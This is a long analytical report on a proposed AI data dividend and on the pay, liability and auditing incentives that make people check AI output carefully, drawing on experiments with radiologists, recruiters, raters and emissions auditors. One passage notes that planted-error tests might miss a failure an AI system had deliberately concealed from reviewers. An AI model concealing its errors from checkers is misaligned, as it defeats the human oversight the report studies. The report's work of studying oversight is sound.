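Alaska has a strong claim to its oil because the state owns the land under its main oil fields. The public doesn't own AI models in that sense, and people disagree about whether supplying the training data gives it a claim to them. Cameron (2026) similarly objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds.

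Alaska also invests in a wide range of assets, so its dividend doesn't depend entirely on oil. Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares. If those shares lost value, people who had come to rely on the $1,000 would lose part of it, although the government wouldn't have bought the shares and Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses. OpenAI's fund would be closer to Alaska's because it would invest in the broader economy as well as AI companies, according to The Decoder.

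### Objections

One objection is that $29 a year wouldn't change anyone's life. Supporters can reply that AI revenue is growing quickly and that a scheme is easier to set up before the sums become large. That is reasonable, but the case for the dividend then depends on future growth, and the dividend wouldn't help people who lose work in the meantime.

The money might do more good elsewhere. Divided among 7 million unemployed people, the same $10 billion would pay about $1,400 each. Anthropic describes work by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, who suggest starting a programme for workers displaced by automation at about $700 million a year. The levy could fund 14 programmes of that size. Fortune reports that Texas and New Mexico use their public funds mainly for education. Defenders of cash can answer that people know their own needs and that equal payments don't require officials to decide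 who lost a job because of AI. But equal payments are a very inefficient way to help people harmed by AI.

An equal dividend also gives nobody a reason to supply better data. Someone who writes careful forum answers gets the same as someone who writes nonsense, and careful raters of AI output get the same as careless ones. Paying by the item would be worse in one way, because people could fill the internet with machine-written reviews to collect the fees. The best reply is that a dividend for past data doesn't need to encourage better data, because developers can buy good new data separately.

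Paying people for their individual data could encourage them to sell their privacy. Poorer people would have the most reason to reveal their medical records or messages, and whoever calculated the payments might need access to everyone's data. Advocates of data unions can reply that companies already collect much of this data for free, and that a union could bargain for limits as well as money. An equal dividend avoids the problem if nobody has to share data to receive it. Vincent and colleagues also mention charging companies more for data with greater privacy implications, which would give them a reason to collect less of it.

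Public ownership could also weaken support for safety rules. If every American received $1,000 a year from AI companies, voters and politicians would have a reason to oppose rules that reduced those companies' profits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. Sanders would address this by giving an independent commission voting shares, which it could use to block harmful decisions. But the commission's seven members would also manage the fund that pays the dividend, so a decision to delay a dangerous model could reduce everyone's payment.

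## What makes people check AI work carefully?

The reason to check AI work carefully has to come from the terms of the job and from what happens when a checker misses something, because a data dividend gives nobody that reason.

Oversight work includes rating answers for training and checking output before anyone relies on it, as when a radiologist confirms an AI's reading of an X-ray, a lawyer signs an AI-drafted document, or an engineer approves AI-written code. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also counts taking over when a system fails and examining failures afterwards as oversight. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the people who do this work are typically experts in the subject or have trained specifically to spot AI failures, and the design of their jobs has been overlooked.

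### Hiring and pay

AI companies often hire raters as contractors through other firms, and pay varies widely. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that people rating Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 with specialist knowledge. One rater said the time allowed for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average.

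Doctors, lawyers and engineers who approve AI output mostly do so as part of an ordinary job, so checking more carefully usually earns them nothing extra. There seem to be no good public figures on how much of their pay is for checking it.

People paid by the case can earn less per hour if they work more carefully. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on reading chest X-rays. They hired most of the radiologists through companies, which they paid $7.50 to $13 per case, and the companies also paid the radiologists per case. The radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient on average. At that pace, a radiologist paid $10 a case would earn about $215 an hour. Slowing down to five minutes per patient would cut that to $120.

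### When is a careful check worth the effort?

Suppose a careful check costs the checker $20 in time and effort and catches 90% of errors, while a careless one costs nothing and catches none. The employer can't see how carefully the checker worked, so it pays a bonus for each error found. If 10% of outputs contain an error, a careful check finds one 9% of the time. The bonus therefore has to exceed $20 / 0.09, or about $222, for a careful check to be worth the checker's while.

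The bonus has to be larger when errors are rarer. The last column of the table assumes that the employer also plants known errors in another 5% of outputs and pays the same bonus for finding them.

| Outputs with a real error | Bonus needed | Bonus needed with planted errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | $222 | $148 |
| 1% | $2,222 | $370 |
| 0.1% | $22,222 | $436 |

Economists call this problem moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when care takes effort, goes unobserved, or mainly benefits others. A better AI makes the problem worse because checkers find fewer errors for the same effort. With a fixed bonus of $500, a careful check is worthwhile only if more than 4.4% of outputs contain an error. If the AI makes errors in 5% of outputs, people check carefully and errors remain in 0.5%. If its error rate then falls to 4%, careful checking is no longer worthwhile and errors remain in all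 4%, so the client receives eight times as many errors from the better AI.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, proves a more general version of this result. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, find something similar for people who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

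If the effort costs $20 and the reward and penalty add up to $100, the last term is 20 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone would then accept the answers of an AI they know is right 75% of the time, because the extra accuracy is worth only $15 on average, less than the cost of the effort.

Checking less is sometimes the right decision. If 0.1% of outputs contain an error and each error costs the client $10,000, a careful check saves $9 on average and costs $20. If each error costs $1 million, the same check saves $900, but the checker has no more reason to do it unless the bonus also rises. Real checkers also care about their reputations and about the people an error would hurt, so many of them will check carefully for a much smaller bonus than the model suggests.

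### What planted errors can test

At the smallest bonus that works, the employer pays an average of about $20 per output with or without planted errors, but planted errors make the checker's income much steadier. If 1% of outputs contain real errors and none are planted, a careful checker has a 40% chance of finding no errors in 100 outputs and earning no bonus. Planted errors reduce that chance to 0.4%.

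Planted errors also let an employer measure care directly, because the employer knows which errors were planted and can count the ones a checker misses. If 400 outputs contain 20 planted errors, a careful checker should find about 18 of them. The employer can then tell a consultant who carefully read a correct draft from one who never opened it. Somebody has to remove any planted errors the checker misses before the client gets the work.

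A test that plants errors in AI work shows only how well people catch the kinds of errors planted. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions and inserted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of digit errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. An employer who planted only digit errors would think that checkers catch four in five errors, when they might be missing two-thirds of the ones that need expertise.

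People can only plant the kinds of errors they have thought of, so a high score for catching planted errors is weak evidence that reviewers would notice an unfamiliar failure, or one that an AI system had deliberately concealed.

A bonus for finding errors also rewards false alarms unless someone verifies the reported errors. In the same experiment, one table had a correct figure that looked wrong to people who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% accepted it. Employers would also need to test checkers on correct work that is hard to judge.

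### Shared rewards and unmeasured work

The economist Bengt Holmström explained in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why sharing a reward encourages free riding. Suppose four people split the profit from a report equally, and one of them could add $60 to that profit by doing a careful check that takes $20 worth of effort. The team would gain $40 overall, but the checker would get only $15 of the $60 and would lose $5. Holmström proved that this problem remains under any rule that shares out exactly what the team earns. One remedy is an outsider who pays everyone a bonus if the result is good and keeps the money if it isn't, but the outsider must be able to recognise a good result.

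Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for what is easy to measure draws effort away from the other parts of a job. A checker who gets a bonus for each wrong figure they find has a reason to go through the tables again instead of asking whether the conclusion follows from them. When an important part of a job can't be measured, a fixed wage may work better than a bonus for the parts that can.

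AI can also weaken the pressure that colleagues put on each other. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work one after another and earn a bonus only if the project succeeds. Each member sees whether the previous one did their job. Members have a strong reason to work because if they slack off, they can expect the others to give up too.

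For example, suppose effort costs each of three workers $20, and the project has a 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% chance of success if none, one, two or all three make an effort. If the first worker slacks off and the others do the same, the chance falls from 80% to 10%, so a bonus of about $29 is enough to motivate the first worker. If an AI that always does its job replaces the second worker, the third sees finished work and makes an effort even when the first slacks off. Slacking off then reduces the chance only to 40%, so the first worker's bonus has to rise to $50.

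In a model where three people work in sequence, the manager does best to keep the middle worker and replace the first or last at random with AI. The manager may also leave some AI capacity unused. Wages rise for the first two workers and stay the same for the last, who still earns the most because no later worker can react to slacking. Checkers usually come last, so the model suggests that they need the largest bonuses and are also the most likely to be replaced. But the model assumes that AI does every job as well as a hard-working person, so it leaves out the errors that make checking necessary.

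### Do people check less when the AI is better?

Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so the right answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus up to $20 for accuracy. At random, they got no AI advice or advice from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and their instructions stated its accuracy. These are the approximate results for the last 32 applications, after adjusting for differences between recruiters:

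| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the worse AI, about 11 seconds more than with the 85% accurate one. The evidence is much weaker for the better-known claim that the worse AI led to better decisions. The gap of one percentage point in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence gave only borderline evidence of a difference.

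Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it blindly, but they reached only 74% because they overruled it, often wrongly. So "falling asleep" also doesn't quite describe what went wrong. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent more time, but this only brought them to about the AI's own accuracy. People did put in less effort with the better AI, but it is far from clear that more effort would have helped.

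The X-ray experiment points to a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess patients with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. The radiologists shifted their assessments towards the AI's predictions but didn't become more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

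The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, so they weren't rushing. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own view, although both were based partly on the same X-ray. Under the best arrangement the researchers found, most cases would go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. The AI dates from 2019, so the right division of cases has probably changed, but people wouldn't learn how to combine a model's predictions with their own judgment just because the model was better.

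### Does extra pay help?

Several experiments found that bonuses made little difference. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to earn $120 for accuracy, with no significant effect. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, which also had no meaningful effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with a bonus and 67.3% without one. Raters with AI help did slightly worse with the bonus. Both differences could be due to chance.

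The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* was small and most people had little hope of winning it, so a larger one might have worked. But money can't help much if people don't know how to find the errors. In the checking model, if a careful check catches 31% of errors instead of 90%, the bonus needed at a 1% error rate rises from $2,222 to $6,452. Training people to find errors might cost less than paying a bonus that large.

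*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes how programmers fail to check AI work carefully. In an experiment, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

How a bonus works may matter more than its size. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify the objects in distorted images, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence on display. They compared three ways of paying:

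- In the ordinary scheme, people earned 6 pence for each right answer.
- In the flat scheme, they earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 pence if they had worked it out themselves.
- In the targeted scheme, they also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for working out the answer themselves, but only where the AI's confidence was low.

Both bonuses reduced how often people simply accepted the AI's suggestion, from about 51% of images to 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. But many people put little effort into solving the images themselves. With the flat bonus, people chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the ordinary scheme, and some admitted that they did it for the money.

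Accuracy barely differed between the schemes, at 64.3% in the ordinary scheme, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and between groups of 60 people, differences that small would ordinarily be well within chance. The targeted bonus looked more useful on images where people tend to beat the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. But it also slowed people down, so they probably gave fewer right answers in total within the five-minute limit.

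In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. They were also more willing to withhold judgment, which would help a checker who would otherwise approve work they didn't understand.

### When a machine checks the person

Sport provides evidence on the effects of accountability because cameras can show whether an official was right. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) examines 698 professional tennis matches from before and after players could ask Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, to review a call. A successful challenge publicly overturns the official's decision.

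There was no sign that officials became careless because the machine would correct them. For balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate before any correction was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, though this could be chance.

But officials began to make different errors. When a ball landed within 20 millimetres of the line, they became more likely to call it in. They wrongly called "in" on 8.6 percentage points more of the balls that were out, and wrongly called "out" on 4.1 points fewer of the balls that were in. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire may face a second contentious decision if it is overturned, about whether to award the point or replay it. Officials seem to have avoided the mistake that would cause them more trouble. Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, so something else could have contributed to the change, but officials also shifted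 their calls within a match after Hawk-Eye had overturned one.

People who check AI work would probably do the same. An employer who punishes missed errors but ignores false alarms should expect many false alarms, and an employer who complains about delays should expect more missed errors.

A single correction may not have a lasting effect. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,447 challenges to baseball umpires' calls in the 2026 season, and the automated system overturned 53.6% of them. Umpires adjusted their calls near the boundary they had just got wrong, but the adjustment didn't consistently last into the next game. Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged, so umpires weren't publicly corrected on those. Planting a few errors in AI work every week might therefore do more good than an annual test with planted errors.

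### Liability and required approval

A penalty for missing an error can replace a bonus for finding one, but only if people later discover missed errors. When 1% of outputs contain errors, the penalty has to exceed $2,222 if people eventually discover every missed error, and $8,889 if they discover only a quarter. Even a careful checker misses one error per thousand outputs, so many checkers would want insurance against the penalty, but full insurance would remove the financial reason to check.

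In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Liability should work fairly well for that kind of error, because the other side's lawyers look up the cases, but it works badly for a market forecast that nobody revisits for years.

A person who is required to approve AI work can sign off without checking it. The EU's AI Act requires more than approval for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override or stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't set the overseers' pay or a minimum time for each decision.

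When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because if a second checker sees only what a careful first checker has let through, errors are ten times rarer and the bonus has to be ten times larger.

The original timetable applied the oversight rule to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

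Developers can also be liable under new EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a developer may owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The rules cover injuries and damage to private property, but they wouldn't compensate a business that relied on the wrong market figure in the $1,000 report.

### Blame for errors people couldn't prevent

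The main objection to holding checkers liable is that they may take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ye applies the idea to people who are formally responsible for a judgment that an AI largely shaped.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to separate an operator's fault from the company's. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the operator, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was looking at a phone. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The operator could have prevented the death by watching the road. But federal investigators criticised Uber for supervising its operators badly and for doing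 too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails.

One answer is to judge checkers by what they did instead of by the outcome. This requires evidence of what a careful person would have caught, which can be gathered by planting errors. Suppose half of all checkers are careless and catch nothing, while careful ones catch 82% of digit slips and 31% of errors that require understanding the rules. A checker who misses a digit slip has an 85% chance of being careless. For a checker who misses one of the harder errors, the chance is only 59%, slightly above the initial 50%, so punishing people for missing those errors would often punish careful checkers.

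Checkers also need enough time, access to the sources, and the power to refuse approval without losing their jobs. An engineer who has to approve 50 changes a day may be competent and honest but still have no realistic way to find a subtle fault. The manager who set that number should then be held responsible for the faults the engineer misses.

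## How does each way of dividing credit and pay affect human oversight?

Even a checker with enough time and the power to refuse approval needs a reason to use them. One can compare ways of dividing credit and pay by whether they give more to a person who checks more carefully. In the table, E marks entries based on a law, an experiment or a reported case, and R marks entries based on reasoning or a mathematical model.

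| Scheme | What earns the reward | Does careful checking earn more? | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of the price | Adding value that the client pays for (R) | A little (R) | Skipping checks that mainly protect other people (R) |
| Copyright or patent | Expression or conception (E) | No (E) | Overstating the human part (R) |
| Name on a scientific paper | Contributing and answering for the work (E) | Only through reputation (R) | Claiming checks that nobody did (R) |
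| Royalty | Supplying works (E) | No (R) | Supplying more works, good or bad (R) |
| Equal dividend | Living in the right place (E) | No (E) | Less fear of dismissal, even for careless work (R) |
| Open bounty | Reporting a real error (E) | Yes, if there is an error to find (R) | Floods of false reports (E) |
| Auditor chosen and paid by the audited company | Keeping the client (R) | No, and it may lose the client (R) | Falsely favourable reports (E) |
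| Auditor paid from a common fund, with rechecks | Accurate reports (E) | Yes (E) | Care only over what the rechecks cover (R) |
| Salary plus a bonus for planted errors | Catching planted errors (R) | Yes (R) | Looking only for familiar errors (R) |

### A share of the price

Suppose a serious error in the $1,000 report would lose the consultant the sale and the $250 Shapley share. If 1% of drafts contain such an error and a careful check catches 90% of them, the check saves the sale in 0.9% of cases. That protects an average of $2.25 of the consultant's income, but the check costs $20 in time and effort. A rule that requires human approval raises the share to $600, and the check then protects an average of $5.40.

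No other split would solve this. Even a consultant who kept the entire $1,000 would protect only $9 by checking, so skipping the check makes sense if the error would hurt nobody else.

But suppose the error would also cost other people $100,000, such as investors who rely on the report. The check then saves them $900 on average, but they don't take part in dividing the price. Including their losses in the Shapley calculation would raise a careful consultant's share by about $450. But the client's $1,000 doesn't include that money, and somebody would have to know whether the consultant had been careful.

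To make the check worthwhile, the consultant needs another $17.75 per report, on average, that depends on care. Any one of these would provide it:

- a bonus of about $1,972 for each real error found;
- a penalty of about $1,972 for each error missed, if every missed error comes to light, or $7,889 if only a quarter do;
- a bonus of about $329 for each error found, if the client also plants errors in another 5% of drafts.

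The penalty can be much smaller than the harm. Making the consultant liable for about 2% of the $100,000 would be enough if every error were discovered, or 8% if only a quarter were. Full liability would cost even a careful consultant up to $100 per report on average, because a careful check still misses one error in ten. Many consultants would refuse the work without a higher fee.

The AI's maker could bear some of the liability instead. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a maker who chooses how accurate to make an AI and a user whose effort nobody can observe. In the model, making users fully liable for harm to others is best if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly. The maker still has a reason to improve the AI, because users who must pay for accidents will pay less for an AI that causes more of them.

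If users overestimate the AI's accuracy, they make too little effort, and the maker can profit from their mistake. Moving some liability to the maker can bring the AI's accuracy closer to the best level and, under certain conditions, lead users to make more effort. But effort in this model means working out what is at stake in a decision, such as whether a patient would benefit from treatment, rather than looking for errors in the AI's answer. The result may therefore not carry over to the consultant.

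### A name on the work

Copyright and patents give no rights to someone who only confirms that an AI's work is correct. They can also take time away from checking, since a consultant who spends an afternoon rewriting paragraphs that were already good to strengthen a copyright claim has less time to check the figures.

Defenders of authorship can point out that a named author has a reputation to protect. The rough calculation above suggests that if a quarter of missed errors come to light, a consultant has enough reason to check when each one that does would cost them about $7,900 of future work. Someone with a regular client could easily have that much at stake, but someone who sells single reports under a username probably wouldn't.

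Reputation works less well when people rarely discover errors. Elson, Hussey and colleagues say in *ERЯOR* that people find most scientific errors by coincidence and that science rarely rewards looking for them. Peer reviewers are often anonymous, so a careful review does little for their public reputation.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also says that reviewers receive little credit for careful feedback, and argues for rewarding them better instead of replacing them with AI. It found that AI reviews were far more alike than human ones and their ratings were less informative about which papers were accepted. The study used only one prompt for its AI reviewers, so better prompts might have produced more varied reviews.

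Ye wants professions to keep crediting people for verifying work, interpreting sources and taking final responsibility, even when an AI did the drafting. This would reduce people's temptation to claim they did the drafting. But if a line saying "checked by" is enough to earn the credit, people can claim it without checking anything.

The Clay Institute withholds its prize until mathematicians accept a proof, which gives the solver a different reason to make the proof easy to check. A clearer explanation that raised the chance of winning $1 million by one percentage point would be worth $10,000 to the solver. The people who check the proof, however, still have no promise of payment. A client could similarly hold back the consultant's $250 for a year in case errors turned up. This would add to the $2.25 only if the error would have gone unnoticed without the delay, so holding back a reward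 works best when the reward is large.

### Royalties and dividends

Royalties pay for works that already exist. People who rate AI answers could receive them only if developers counted ratings as contributions to the model, and even then royalties might not reward care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a model's later performance is a delayed and noisy guide to any one rater's effort, because developers mix many people's ratings. Paying raters by their influence on the model could even favour careless ones, because a careless rating that contradicts hundreds of others may change the model more than a careful one that agrees with them.

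The payment rules in *Compensation Design* don't solve this either, because they assume that a platform can see what contributors do, though not what it costs them. An employer can't see how carefully somebody checked the work.

An equal dividend doesn't depend on checking, but it might help people refuse bad conditions or report problems, depending heavily on the amount. For a rater who earns $16 an hour, a dividend of $29 a year is less than two hours' pay and $1,000 is about a week and a half of full-time pay, so few people could leave a job on either amount.

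Much larger payments haven't clearly led to better jobs. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, but the researchers found no improvement in job quality. The experiment didn't involve AI raters or test whether people with more money were more willing to report problems.

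The evidence is better for rewards that depend on reporting. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees of large US companies brought 41% of fraud cases to light in health care and 14% in other industries. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect part of the money it recovers, and this reward is more often available in health care because the government pays for much of it. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

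A dividend could also make people less careful, because someone with another source of income has less to lose from being fired for careless work. At $29 a year, neither effect is likely to be noticeable.

### Bounties for errors

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. The ERROR project, based at the University of Bern, does something similar for science. It pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. Because of the fixed fee, a reviewer who carefully checks a correct paper still gets paid.

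The project concentrates on highly cited papers, where an error could mislead the most people. It needs the authors' permission because only they can supply the data and code. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024) explains that the project therefore rewards authors for taking part. Authors who suspect a serious problem can still refuse. The project's 250,000 francs would cover 250 checks at the full fee, before any bonuses or payments to authors. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers find more errors with the bonus than with the fee alone.

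Bounties open to everyone can overwhelm the people who read the reports. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 because they were receiving too many worthless AI-generated reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. They had first required anyone sending a report to say whether AI had helped, but people almost immediately stopped answering honestly. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project still accepts security reports but doesn't pay for them, as curl (2026) confirmed in February.

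People had a financial reason to keep sending AI-written reports, even if few of them found real flaws. Suppose a report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning a $1,000 bounty. The sender makes an average of $9 per report. If each report takes an hour to read, the maintainers spend an average of 100 hours for every real flaw. A $20 deposit, refunded only if the flaw is real, would turn the sender's $9 profit into an average loss of about $11. But it would also discourage honest people who weren't sure what they had found.

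ERROR avoids the flood by paying for agreed reviews of particular papers. A company that wants outsiders to find errors in an AI's work could do the same, but it would miss errors that only an uninvited outsider would notice.

### Checkers whom the developer doesn't pay

The best evidence on who should pay checkers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits in the ordinary system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Some auditors charged less than the measurements would cost, so they presumably hadn't taken all of them.

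For about half of 473 plants, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a common fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors became 80% less likely to report false compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones.

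The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much independent payment achieved alone. Reporting improved further in the second year, which is weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a separate part of the trial in which government inspections doubled from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but the extra inspections alone didn't significantly reduce pollution. The researchers, whose analysis was preliminary, think this was because any punishment was still several steps away.

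AI companies' current arrangements look more like Gujarat's old system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Most get no more access than an ordinary user, and they typically work under confidential contracts. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promise is voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

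If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who writes a damaging report may lose the client. A common fund that assigned auditors at random would remove that threat. Such a fund would be harder to run than the one in Gujarat, because fewer people can do the work and companies would have to trust auditors they did not choose with their secrets.

Rechecking an AI audit would also be harder than having a second engineer measure the same chimney, because there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an audit can be right about a company's best-known product but miss a riskier model that only its staff use.

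### Salaries with random audits

Most people who check AI work earn a wage, so an employer might recheck some of their work at random. This worked in Gujarat, where false reports were common, but it works badly when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a checker who approves everything without reading it will pass 99% of the rechecks.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay rises with the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to keep people making a given effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds for any such formula, including those based on random spot checks. With simple payments per correct answer, the pay needed grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate, so cutting the AI's error rate to a tenth can make the same effort about ten times as expensive.

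Employers may respond by giving up on human checks. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that a firm may rationally delay using a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Oversight is easier when an AI fails in predictable places, because people can concentrate on those.

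Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small, random share of tasks and paying a bonus for correcting them. In their simplest example, perfect care costs a checker 50 cents per task. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is $16, the checker will choose to catch 80% of errors. The bonuses cost the employer 64 cents per task on average, whether the AI is wrong once in ten tasks or once in a million.

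This works only if checkers can't recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier, because these look like the AI's ordinary failures. Their full method also chooses which items people should label. In tests on survey and protein data, it cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70–80%. But the checkers were simulated and behaved as the theory assumes, so the tests don't show how paid people would respond.

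In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) had 90 people choose the better of two AI answers to a series of questions, some of which were tests. The obvious tests contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", while the hidden ones looked like the other questions but had a clear right answer. Passing the hidden tests was a better sign than passing the obvious ones that somebody had rated the other questions accurately.

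That makes hidden tests a better way to decide who gets a bonus, but it doesn't show that a bonus makes anyone more careful. The researchers also recommend choosing questions with very certain answers. Those are probably easy, so they may catch inattentive people but miss those who lack the expertise for harder cases.

Many ratings can't be checked against a correct one, because two careful people can prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking whether a rater's choices are consistent with each other. A careless rater could presumably pass this check by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

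The same paper finds that a bonus with a single pass mark lets raters save effort by aiming just above it. As the employer monitors more answers, pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal result faster than a pass-mark bonus does. Going from 100 monitored answers to 400 cuts the shortfall from that ideal to roughly a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% with a pass mark.

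An earlier experiment, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found no benefit from paying raters for accuracy, perhaps partly because the pass mark was too high. Raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate, but only if they were right at least 80% of the time. Without AI help, they averaged less than 70%, so many may have seen little chance of earning it.
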